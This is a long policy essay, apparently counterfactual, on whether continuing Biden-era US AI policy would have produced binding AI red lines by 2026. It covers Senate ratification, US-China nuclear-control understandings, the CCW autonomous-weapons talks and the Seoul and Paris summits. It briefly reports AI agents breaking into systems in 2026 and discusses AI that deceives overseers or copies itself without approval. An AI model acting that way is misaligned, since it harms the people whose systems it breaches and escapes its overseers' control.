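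The nuclear ban uses almost the same words as the sentence the State Department removed from its Political Declaration in 2023. The Pentagon had also used them in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. The administration was evidently willing to impose this limit on itself even after it stopped asking dozens of other governments to endorse it.

A domestic ban of this kind binds American officials because the president is their superior, but it is not an international obligation. No other state could hold the United States legally responsible if an agency broke it, and a later president could cancel it without consulting anyone abroad. States do sometimes bind themselves by public announcement, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had done by saying it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But France had made that promise to the world, whereas Biden's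 framework gave instructions to American agencies.

The bans initially outlasted Biden's presidency. Sullivan said in the same interview that the Trump administration had not discarded the memorandum, but Trump replaced it in June 2026. It is uncertain which bans survived. The nuclear ban has separate support in a defence law of December 2024, in which Congress stated that AI should not weaken the principle that humans carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

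The memorandum also directed agencies to work with allies on a "stable, responsible, and rights-respecting governance framework", according to Just Security. A government continuing Biden's policy could have offered allies its own list of bans as a first draft, since the United States would not have had to change anything to comply.

### The Senate and the ways around it

A president who wants to ratify a treaty submits it to the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee decides whether to send it to a vote, and senators can attach conditions. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can defeat a treaty if all 100 vote. In the continuity scenario, the Senate still has 53 Republicans after the 2024 election, so a president continuing Biden's policy would have needed at least 20 of their votes even if every Democrat had agreed.

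Those Republicans would have heard objections like the one in NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. It argues that China wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat, while American law would force American companies to obey. The claim about Chinese intentions is speculative, but a senator who doubted that inspectors would catch a violation could vote no without believing it.

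Presidents often avoid the Senate by making executive agreements, which bind the United States under international law just as treaties do. In 2013 the Obama administration joined the Minamata Convention on mercury this way, because existing American law allowed it to carry out the convention's terms.

Binding AI companies through an executive agreement would have been hard, because such an agreement can't impose new duties on companies unless a law already gives the president that power. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests, and Brookings noted that conservatives attacked even this as an abuse of the law. Using the same act to forbid a company to build or release a model would have been a much bolder step, and companies would probably have sued.

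The obstacle is more explicit for weapons, because a 1961 law, as amended, allows only a treaty or further legislation to commit the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". A ban on autonomous weapons would presumably be such a limit. Executive agreements are also easy for a later president to leave. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without the Senate's approval, and Trump has withdrawn from it twice.

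A president could probably have signed a binding executive agreement promising other governments that American agencies would not do what Biden had already forbidden them to do. The obvious candidate was a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Such an agreement would have been a red line with legal force, and it would not have needed the votes of 67 senators or a new law. The Biden administration does not seem to have sought one. Its statement with China on human control of nuclear launches was a political commitment without legal force.

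### Congress

Brookings expected a Harris government to be limited to existing presidential powers unless Congress acted. A law passed by simple majorities in both houses could have given the president more power over AI companies. Brookings counted 298 bills relevant to AI from 2017 to mid-2024, 183 of them introduced after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

Congress did little better after Biden left. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires companies to tell the government about AI safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, had stalled. Some other proposals were still at an early stage, such as *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office. Others asked for little, such as S. 3952, which includes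 a title on "voluntary" standards.

The later failures are weaker evidence of what would have happened under a different president, because some of those bills might have passed if a president had campaigned for them. Sullivan said in 2025 that the Trump administration had sent "a very clear signal they don't want to see legislation". In March 2026 the White House opposed new regulatory bodies and proposed that federal rules override state laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The failures before 2025 are stronger evidence, because they happened under a president who had asked for legislation and while his party controlled the Senate.

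### What Biden's officials have said since leaving office

Sullivan, who has spoken and written about AI more than most of his former colleagues, has made arguments that weigh against fixing permanent limits early. In the 2025 interview he said that it was hard to settle rules amid "profound uncertainty" about where the technology was going. He wanted the government to prepare standards and powers it could use when necessary. He took the possibility of catastrophe from superintelligence seriously but called such questions "too imponderable at the moment", and preferred to work on nearer risks such as cyberattacks.

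In January 2026 he addressed arms control directly. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, says that the comparison with nuclear treaties has "some merit" but that AI requires "more innovative approaches than arms control". Like Vaynman and Volpe, he points to the overlap between civilian and military uses and to the difficulty of inspection, since inspectors can count missiles but not algorithms. He adds three other reasons:

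- Some of the danger comes from terrorists, or from AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, and not from rival states.
- Competing private companies build the technology in the United States, so negotiators would have to involve them.
- Experts disagree about how fast AI will improve, whereas nuclear negotiators basically knew what they were dealing with.

Sullivan concludes that the two governments should begin talks at once, even if these are modest at first. His reasons for caution are sound when applied to a system of inspections, but much weaker when applied to a short ban on a specific act. A government can promise that a human will make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon without anyone having to count algorithms, although checking that it keeps the promise would be harder.

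Sullivan puts the American lead first in most of his writing. *The Tech High Ground* (Sullivan, 2026) sets out four aims for US technology strategy. Three concern American strength in industry, military innovation and the world's digital infrastructure. The fourth is a stable relationship with China, with enough cooperation to avoid a race to the bottom. At Harvard in October 2026, he said the US led China in the most advanced AI by about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", meaning releasing more powerful models more slowly, but he expected the two countries to negotiate something eventually.

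Chris McGuire, who worked at the National Security Council under Biden, is less hopeful. The Trump–Xi summit of September 2026 produced mainly further talks and a channel for reporting incidents. McGuire said these modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, a different US president would have achieved little more with China.

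These statements are imperfect evidence. A former official who hopes to serve again has reason to sound tough on China, and Sullivan's remark about pacing describes what Beijing would accept rather than his own position. But former officials can also recommend a treaty without diplomatic consequences, and neither man does so in these statements. Sullivan's view in 2026 resembles the Biden administration's policy, which was to talk with China, stay ahead of it and avoid commitments that nobody can check.

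### Whether the AI incidents of 2026 would have changed this

Sullivan said in 2025 that Congress usually acts on complicated subjects only after real-world harm, and he cited the Patriot Act, which followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were alarming but did far less damage than those attacks. The reporting bills were still stalled that autumn, although a president who supported them might have used the break-ins to advance them.

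Even Trump had moved some way towards government oversight of AI. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he signed an executive order on the subject on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* argues that the order, like Biden's, rests on the idea that the government should see powerful models before the public does. An earlier draft had proposed a 90-day review, which the signed version cut to 30 days after industry objected.

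If an administration hostile to regulation went this far, a government that already required safety reports would probably have gone further by December. It could have extended Biden's reporting duties to cover incidents, and perhaps required outside audits. Incident reporting would also have helped diplomacy. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a US–China incident channel would first require both governments to make their own companies report serious incidents.

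These steps lead most naturally to an agreement on sharing information. A government frightened by escaping agents might also have wanted to ban some of what they did, such as unauthorized hacking. But the agents were American systems, so a ban would mainly have required Washington to control its own companies, which it could have started doing without a treaty.

The same incidents also might not have happened in the continuity scenario. Officials who had been reading companies' safety reports throughout 2025 might have noticed the danger earlier, which would have reduced both the harm and the pressure for new rules.

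### The White House Accord as a comparison

Trump's main response to the summer's incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a one-page document he signed with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

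The accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, let an independent outsider assess it, and appoint a board committee to oversee the other three layers. One phrase, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), resembles a red line: companies should ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

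Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, treats this as a name for industry self-regulation. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government criticizes the wording more precisely. The companies say only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls, and the former official argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The companies say later in the text that they "are committed to doing this", which is firmer but still has no legal force.

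The accord also leaves out most of what a regulator would want. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* points out that it does not define terms such as "alignment", set consequences for a breach or mention slowing development. Lee and Hedlin add that companies do not have to report problems to regulators. The accord also has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

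Some of these companies had asked for more than the accord required of them. In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for regulation of all the leading American AI companies, with compulsory transparency and outside audits. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to let evaluators work inside his company. A White House that wanted legal duties would have had at least two of the main companies partly on its side. The accord's weakness therefore largely reflects what this president wanted.

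The accord's voluntary form proves little either, because Biden also started with voluntary pledges before imposing binding duties, and Trump's text allows for later "laws or regulations".

A government continuing Biden's policy would have wanted binding limits more than Trump did, but it would probably have had less chance of getting them ratified. Republican senators who would distrust a Democrat's AI treaty with China might accept the same treaty from a president of their own party.

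### A treaty and a declaration

A government continuing Biden's policy would probably not have accepted a treaty that limited autonomous weapons or banned companies from developing certain kinds of AI. Biden's officials had objected in detail to new law on such weapons. His administration had required companies to disclose information but had never proposed such a ban, and it lacked the legal power to enforce one. A continuing government might well have signed another broad convention like the Council of Europe's, but would very probably not have ratified it by December 2026. The best chance of a binding red line was a narrow executive agreement on nuclear launches, which the president could have concluded without Senate approval, but Biden's administration had shown no sign of wanting one.

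A government continuing Biden's policy would more likely than not have supported a short political declaration by the end of 2026, particularly after the summer's incidents. Biden's administration had already put several limits into its own rules, liked voluntary texts and was good at collecting endorsements. The declaration could have included human control of nuclear launches, a ban on AI-generated images of child abuse and a promise to stop AI agents from breaking into other people's systems. The main reason for doubt is still the nuclear sentence that officials dropped in 2023. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, even Trump, who opposed global regulation, reached an understanding with Xi in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The two leaders did not put it in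 writing, which a government continuing Biden's policy would probably have tried to do.

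## Would China and Russia have agreed?

A US president could have turned the Shenzhen understanding into a written text only if Xi had wanted one too. Any red line meant to restrain the major military powers needed both his consent and Vladimir Putin's. Both men governed throughout the Biden and Trump years, so comparing what they accepted under each president suggests how much American policy mattered to them. The comparison is only a rough guide, because AI also became far more capable between 2024 and 2026 and armies came to rely on it more.

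### Chip controls and the Geneva talks of May 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It tightened the rules a year later. Officials justified the rules by pointing to the Chinese military, but three weeks before the first ones were issued, national security adviser Jake Sullivan had said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such chips. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to hold back Chinese AI in general.

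This grievance got in the way of the first formal talks on AI between the two governments, which met in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold a second round. The Americans came to discuss the dangers of AI, but the Chinese delegation wanted the United States to lift its restrictions on chips, according to Kommersant, a Russian newspaper.

The controls also make safety proposals harder to trust. Suppose Washington proposed a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Anna Sytnik of St Petersburg State University told Kommersant that the United States might see such limits as a restraint on its technological lead, while China might see them as an attempt to lock in that lead under the guise of safety. China already reasons this way about nuclear weapons. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and it wants both to make substantial cuts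 before it accepts limits of its own, as Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. A cap on quantities tends to favour whoever is ahead, whereas a ban on a specific act, such as letting AI launch a nuclear weapon, restricts both sides equally, so China would probably accept a ban more readily.

The continuity scenario keeps Biden's chip controls, because they were part of his AI policy, including the January 2025 rule that limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Trump rescinded that rule, and in late 2025 he let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue. A government continuing Biden's policy would therefore have had less to offer on this subject, which China had raised in Geneva. This may not have mattered much, since the Chinese authorities showed little interest in the H200 and were counting on Huawei's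 chips instead.

The dispute over chips did not prevent small agreements either. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The state-run Global Times, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries had both objected. Xi met Trump anyway, and the official Chinese account of their meeting did not mention chips. China can evidently keep this dispute separate from promises that require little of it, but it seems much less likely to do so for a treaty that let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

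### The nuclear promise of November 2024

Six months after Geneva, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The White House and the Chinese government both reported that the two presidents had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Descriptions of this promise vary. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, writes that the two presidents "signed an agreement", while Sandia National Laboratories more cautiously writes that they "jointly agreed". Sandia's wording is more accurate, because each government only published the commitment in its own summary of the meeting. This is a weak form of commitment, but anyone can compare the summaries to check that they describe the same promise.

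In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had already made to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. China had done so by the time Biden left office, but Russia had not.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen in 2026

Trump raised AI with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and told reporters on the way home that the two countries would probably work together on limits. Bessent said that the United States could seek an agreement because its companies were ahead. According to Kommersant, he described a protocol on best practices that would keep advanced models out of the hands of non-state groups. Such a protocol would restrict criminals and terrorists more than it would restrict either government.

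In September the two leaders met again in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Each government was to use it to warn the other of serious AI incidents before a misunderstanding could become a security crisis. VOA reported that by mid-November the channel was still not operating and senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly. Bessent had said the two sides would use the Shenzhen talks to work out how to issue these warnings and how to share ways of testing advanced AI. After the meeting, The Straits Times still described the channel's scope and operation as unclear.

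The claim that Trump and Xi agreed on military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November rests on Bessent's account on CNBC the next day, and his wording varied. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first phrase would cover a drone's choice of a single target. The other two might cover only the decision to begin an attack, after which the drone could choose targets for itself.

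The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own appeal and does not mention military decisions. It does report that the two countries agreed on a plan for developing their relationship, so it did not leave out all agreements.

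No joint text seems to exist, according to VOA, though Xi may have agreed to more in private than Xinhua reported. American diplomats gave Bessent some support that same week, when they told a weapons conference in Geneva that the two presidents had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but this doesn't show that the presidents agreed on it.

Another reason for caution about American accounts of what Xi has accepted is that the White House seems to have described a minor matter, what to call AI, as settled when Beijing did not treat it that way. In September, CBS News reported, the White House said that Xi and Trump had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Two months later Xinhua was still calling it artificial intelligence.

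Trump's position is also confusing. He said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. On the same day, he gave a speech that Euronews covered under the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he accepts rules agreed between the US and China but rejects rules run by an international body. That would leave room for a bilateral red line but little room for the global one proposed in the Call.

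### The two understandings compared

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The same point in both governments' written accounts | Bessent's description in an interview |
| Scope | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any" military decisions by AI, or only "major" operations |
| Standard | Human control | Human involvement |
| Verification | None | None |
| Legal force | Political commitment only | Political commitment at most |

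The 2026 understanding is much broader and much less definite. Involvement is also a lower standard than control, and even approval given without thought would meet it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations.

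The two would be about equally hard to verify. Nobody can inspect another country's nuclear command system to confirm that a person makes the final decision, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would check the Shenzhen understanding. The governments would also have to agree on which operations count as major. An unwritten promise can bind a state, as France's did over nuclear tests, but it would be very hard to show that either state had bound itself this way, because the two governments have not publicly described the same promise.

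On one reading of this record, it mattered little which party governed in Washington. Xi gave each president one general promise about human control but gave neither a working system of talks or inspections. Both administrations restricted China's access to chips. A year before Shenzhen, Werbach wrote that the two administrations had more in common on substance than their rhetoric suggested, and that the safety of the most advanced models was the area for cooperation that remained under both. The underlying interests had hardly changed. Beijing and Washington both want to prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake, and both want to stay free to use AI in fighting wars.

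The other reading is that American engagement produced results whenever a president tried it. Biden and Xi recognised the need for talks on AI in November 2023 and made their nuclear promise in Lima a year later. Trump raised the subject in Beijing in May 2026, and within six months he had an agreement in principle on a channel and at least a verbal understanding. Eighteen months passed between the Lima promise and the Beijing talks. In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories observed that the Trump administration had not yet said whether it would continue the dialogue, and recommended using the nuclear promise as the basis for official talks on military AI more widely. A government continuing Biden's policy might have begun such talks in 2025.

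Presidential attempts did not always succeed. The Geneva talks produced no agreement and no second meeting. The results that did come were reached at summits, where both leaders want something to announce. Speaking about farm trade, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two sides may start with something relatively easy to show results. The same may apply to AI, where a promise to keep humans in charge is about as easy as an agreement can be.

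The second reading still explains declarations better. China's willingness to make AI promises that were easy to keep seems to have been fairly stable, and how many it made depended partly on whether the US asked. With eighteen more months, an administration that favored written statements could quite plausibly have got Xi to include human control of nuclear weapons, and perhaps of other major military decisions, in a joint statement by the end of 2026. The first reading fits better for limits that China would have found hard to keep, since it offered none to either president.

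### What China would have banned

China has long sounded more willing than the United States to accept new law on autonomous weapons. In April 2018 it told the CCW's expert group that it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. In November 2026 it was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to The Guardian's report on the Geneva conference, as summarised by the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine.

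China's definition of these weapons takes away most of what it offers. Its 2018 position paper listed five basic characteristics:

- the weapon is lethal;
- it operates without human intervention or control through the whole task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and can expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

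Most governments would call a drone an autonomous weapon if it flies to an area, recognises a tank and destroys it without human approval. The drone falls outside the Chinese definition if its operator can recall it or if it attacks only tanks. In 2022 China proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" weapons, which cannot be stopped and attack indiscriminately, and to regulate "acceptable" ones that stay under human control. No army has much use for the "unacceptable" kind, so the ban would barely restrict China. The American draft articles of 2023 would also have changed little, because they prohibited only what was already unlawful.

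The United States and China could have agreed to a treaty that combined the two lists. It would have had some value as a precedent, but it would hardly have changed what either country was building. China's later support for a protocol is hard to interpret, because China could expect others to block one. It abstained on the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2024 and 2025, when its vote could not have stopped them and supporting them would have done it no harm.

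China would have found some of the Call's other examples harder to accept. Werbach notes that it uses facial recognition widely, including to enforce its policies towards the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in its north-west. A ban on mass surveillance would therefore have required it to give up something it values. He also doubts that either country would renounce using AI to find unknown flaws in an opponent's software or to recruit agents. Those abilities alarmed governments in the summer of 2026, and both states would like to keep them for themselves.

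Limits on AI that escapes its operators' control look more promising. A ban on systems that copy themselves without permission or that nobody can shut down would fit Xi's phrase about human control, and no government has an obvious military use for such systems. Neither Biden nor Trump seems to have proposed such a ban to China, so its reaction to a specific text is unknown.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

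Russia's position is clearest from the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, the same week as the Shenzhen meetings. The parties had to decide what should follow the expert group's work on autonomous weapons. The most detailed account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), in which Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an organisation that favours a treaty, reconstructs how the text changed in talks that were partly closed to outsiders.

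Russia held up the conference's agenda on the Monday in a dispute about observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) also reported. Once the parties turned to the main subject, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and some, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish within a year. The proposal was then scaled back.

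| When | What the draft would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Unsettled: "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
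| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

By two in the morning, the text no longer included a commitment to a treaty. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The talks ended shortly before five.

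The change of noun probably mattered more than the change of verb, because "elaborate" can lead to binding law. In 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the treaty in 2024. But that committee was set up to write a convention, while the Geneva decision calls only for an "instrument", which could be a protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines. According to Anews, a Turkish news site, the expert group has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status. The parties must then agree on that status by consensus, which gives Russia and the United States another chance to refuse.

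Officials described the same decision much more favourably than Løvold did. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", although António Guterres had wanted such an instrument by the end of 2026. Julien Thorneycroft, the Swiss ambassador who presided, was pleased that the parties had agreed to begin work on an international instrument after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that they had not agreed to negotiate a binding one. These judgements differ mostly because the decision went further than the expert group's earlier mandate, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument, but fell well short of what most states had asked for that week.

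### Which objections were Russian and which were American

In the remarks that Anews reports, neither Nakamitsu nor Thorneycroft blames a particular country. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, but the events he describes do not support blaming them equally. He says that on the last night only Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". He also passes on hearsay from the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. That account fits what the delegation did.

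Unnamed diplomats who took part told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks and had not acted in good faith, while the Americans had looked for a statement that everyone could accept, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* ("Killer robots are already here"). The diplomats may have had reasons to be kinder to Washington than to Moscow, but their account is useful because it agrees with Løvold's details and not with his headline.

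American objections were about the content and timing of an agreement. The delegation opposed a binding treaty and proposed taking five years to agree on a mandate, according to RBC-Ukraine. In September the Americans and Russians had spent about fifteen hours amending the expert group's report. They removed a requirement that a person check, before a strike, the military targets that AI had identified. Two months later Bessent told CNBC that humans must always be involved in military decisions. If the administration had taken his broader wording literally, it would have had no reason to remove that requirement, so the narrower wording is probably closer to American policy.

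A Biden-style delegation would probably have accepted "prohibitions and restrictions", because the Biden administration's own draft articles of 2023 contained prohibitions. It might have kept the sentence in the September report about checking targets, though its preference for "judgment" over "control" makes that uncertain. It would also have resisted a promise of binding law, as the Biden administration had since 2021. The most one could expect from it in November 2026 was therefore support for something like the 2 a.m. text.

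Russia rejected that text, and under the consensus rule its objection would have been enough to block a binding mandate in that forum, whatever the United States did. The change in US policy could have been decisive there only if American support would have changed Russia's position.

### Would Russia have held out alone?

Governments find it uncomfortable to object alone, because every other delegation then knows whom to blame. A government that blocks a text together with the United States can say that the major military powers share its doubts. On this argument, the change in US policy in 2025 gave Russia political cover that it would not have had if Biden's policy had continued.

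Russia's conduct during the Biden administration gives little reason to think it would have agreed to red lines. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, it refused to let the expert group open its formal session. In December 2024, the United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. That resolution could not have bound Russia, which had even more reason to oppose a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

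Russia would not have been quite alone in opposing a binding treaty. Antena 3 reports that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany all preferred a non-binding agreement at the 2026 conference. Most of these are American allies, and some might have changed their position if Washington had. But Biden's officials did not want a binding treaty either, so in the continuity scenario Washington would not have been asking them to change. Russia does seem to have been isolated on the last night, when it refused to accept the word "negotiate", but its isolation did not change its position.

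There is some evidence that Russia can be persuaded, as long as the wording leaves it free to refuse a treaty later. It accepted a stronger mandate for the expert group in November 2023, when Biden was in office, and the instruction to elaborate an instrument in 2026. A more helpful American delegation might have won a firmer term than "instrument" or kept the reference to prohibitions. Pressure from China might have achieved more, because Russia depends so heavily on Chinese trade. But there is no public sign that Beijing tried, and since it preferred a narrow ban, it had little reason to use its influence to get a wide one.

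Russia is more flexible about general declarations. After Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the White House said that they had "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Kang. None of the commitments he reports mentions AI. But if Putin would endorse that statement, he might also have endorsed one about keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, as China had in 2024. This is only a possibility, because Russia did not match China's promise while Biden was president. A political declaration could also have gone ahead without Russia, as the one on military AI did in 2023.

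Russia cannot block a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, whether in the General Assembly or in talks that willing states set up themselves. It can only vote against the text or stay away. After the conference, the Red Cross reminded governments that a month earlier, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee had supported a call for negotiations. A treaty made without Russia would not cover Russian weapons, and probably not American or Chinese ones, but many supporters of limits think it worth having because it would restrain its members and put pressure on other states. Russia's refusal can therefore explain why the CCW produced no mandate for a treaty, but not why the states that wanted a treaty did not start negotiating without Russia.

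## Did other governments follow Washington or change course on their own?

Governments that wanted firm limits on AI could have started negotiating without Russia's consent, but they may have been reluctant to start without the United States. If the 2025 change in US policy was decisive, other governments should have backed away from such limits after January 2025, and done so in response to Washington. Dates can rule out that cause in some cases, since a government that changed course in early 2024 was not reacting to Trump's return. Stated reasons are weaker evidence, because few governments admit to following another.

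### The promise made at Seoul

On 22 May 2024, eight months before Trump took office, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed on the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) at the second AI summit, in Seoul. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of the most advanced AI would be severe, but they did not promise to agree on any. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, which France was to host in February 2025.

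The United States, Britain and France signed, as did India and Israel, which had not joined the American declaration on military AI. China did not sign, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), though the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that Chinese officials joined that day's discussions on safety. Sixteen AI companies, one of them Chinese, had made separate voluntary commitments the day before.

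The severe risks the ministers had in mind were AI that gives terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without human approval. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described the promise at the time as a plan to set "red lines". The Global Call later included self-copying AI among its examples.

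A threshold in the Seoul sense is weaker than a red line. It marks the point where a risk would be severe "without appropriate mitigations", so a developer with good enough safeguards could go past it. Agreed thresholds would still have been useful, because governments would have had to specify which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, which a ban on self-copying AI would also require.

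Governments did not present agreed thresholds at the Paris summit. TVC News (2025) noted that the summit was supposed to define red lines and concluded that it "went the other way". Anthropic called it a "missed opportunity". Companies, however, had promised in Seoul to publish, before the Paris summit, frameworks for measuring the risks of their models, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all did so in the first ten days of February 2025. The change of president had not stopped them from meeting that deadline.

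### When Paris turned to investment

France had begun to put growth first well before the American election of 5 November 2024. In December 2023, days after negotiators reached a political agreement on the EU's AI Act, President Emmanuel Macron criticised it and warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. In March 2024 a commission he had asked for advice on AI proposed spending about €5 billion a year on the technology for five years. The commission's co-chair, Anne Bouverot, later organised the Paris summit as Macron's special envoy.

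The name of the summit changed early too. Britain called the Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit, but by May 2024 the Seoul ministers were calling the French one the "AI Action Summit". The name alone is weak evidence, and the same ministers gave the Paris meeting safety work to do. But by October 2024 Csernatoni was complaining that the organisers had played down safety in favour of economic growth. When Macron opened the summit by promoting €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private, he was continuing a policy that was more than a year old.

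The policy turn therefore did not cause the French shift towards investment. It is less clear when the organisers gave up on thresholds. That date matters more for red lines, because a host can seek investment and still publish a list of dangerous abilities. The policy turn was partly responsible if officials were still working on proposals in December 2024 and stopped once they knew that the new administration would reject them, but not if they had let the work lapse by summer 2024.

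Even in the second case, the promise might still have been kept if the US government had continued Biden's policy. The United States had signed the Seoul statement, and in November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of the AI safety institutes, which had the technical staff to draft thresholds. It could have asked for an annex to the Paris declaration, or a separate statement by the 27 countries and the EU. France would have had little reason to refuse, since a side document would not have spoiled the investment announcements. This is speculation, but it would not have required much from anyone. China would probably not have signed, just as it did not sign the Seoul statement, although it did sign the Paris declaration, which contained no thresholds.

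### Britain's refusal

Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration on the same day as the United States, but for nearly the opposite reason. Vance had warned against too much regulation. TVC News reported that a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with the harder questions about national security. On this account, Britain objected that France had abandoned the agenda set at Bletchley.

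That objection may have been sincere, but a government that finds a text too weak can sign it and ask for more next time. Other British decisions from the same months look more like an effort to stay close to Washington. In July 2024 Starmer's new government had promised legislation on the most powerful AI models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. The same month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Mitk.am's 2026 report that Britain feared alienating the White House fits this pattern, as does Britain's absence from the Finnish and Norwegian declaration.

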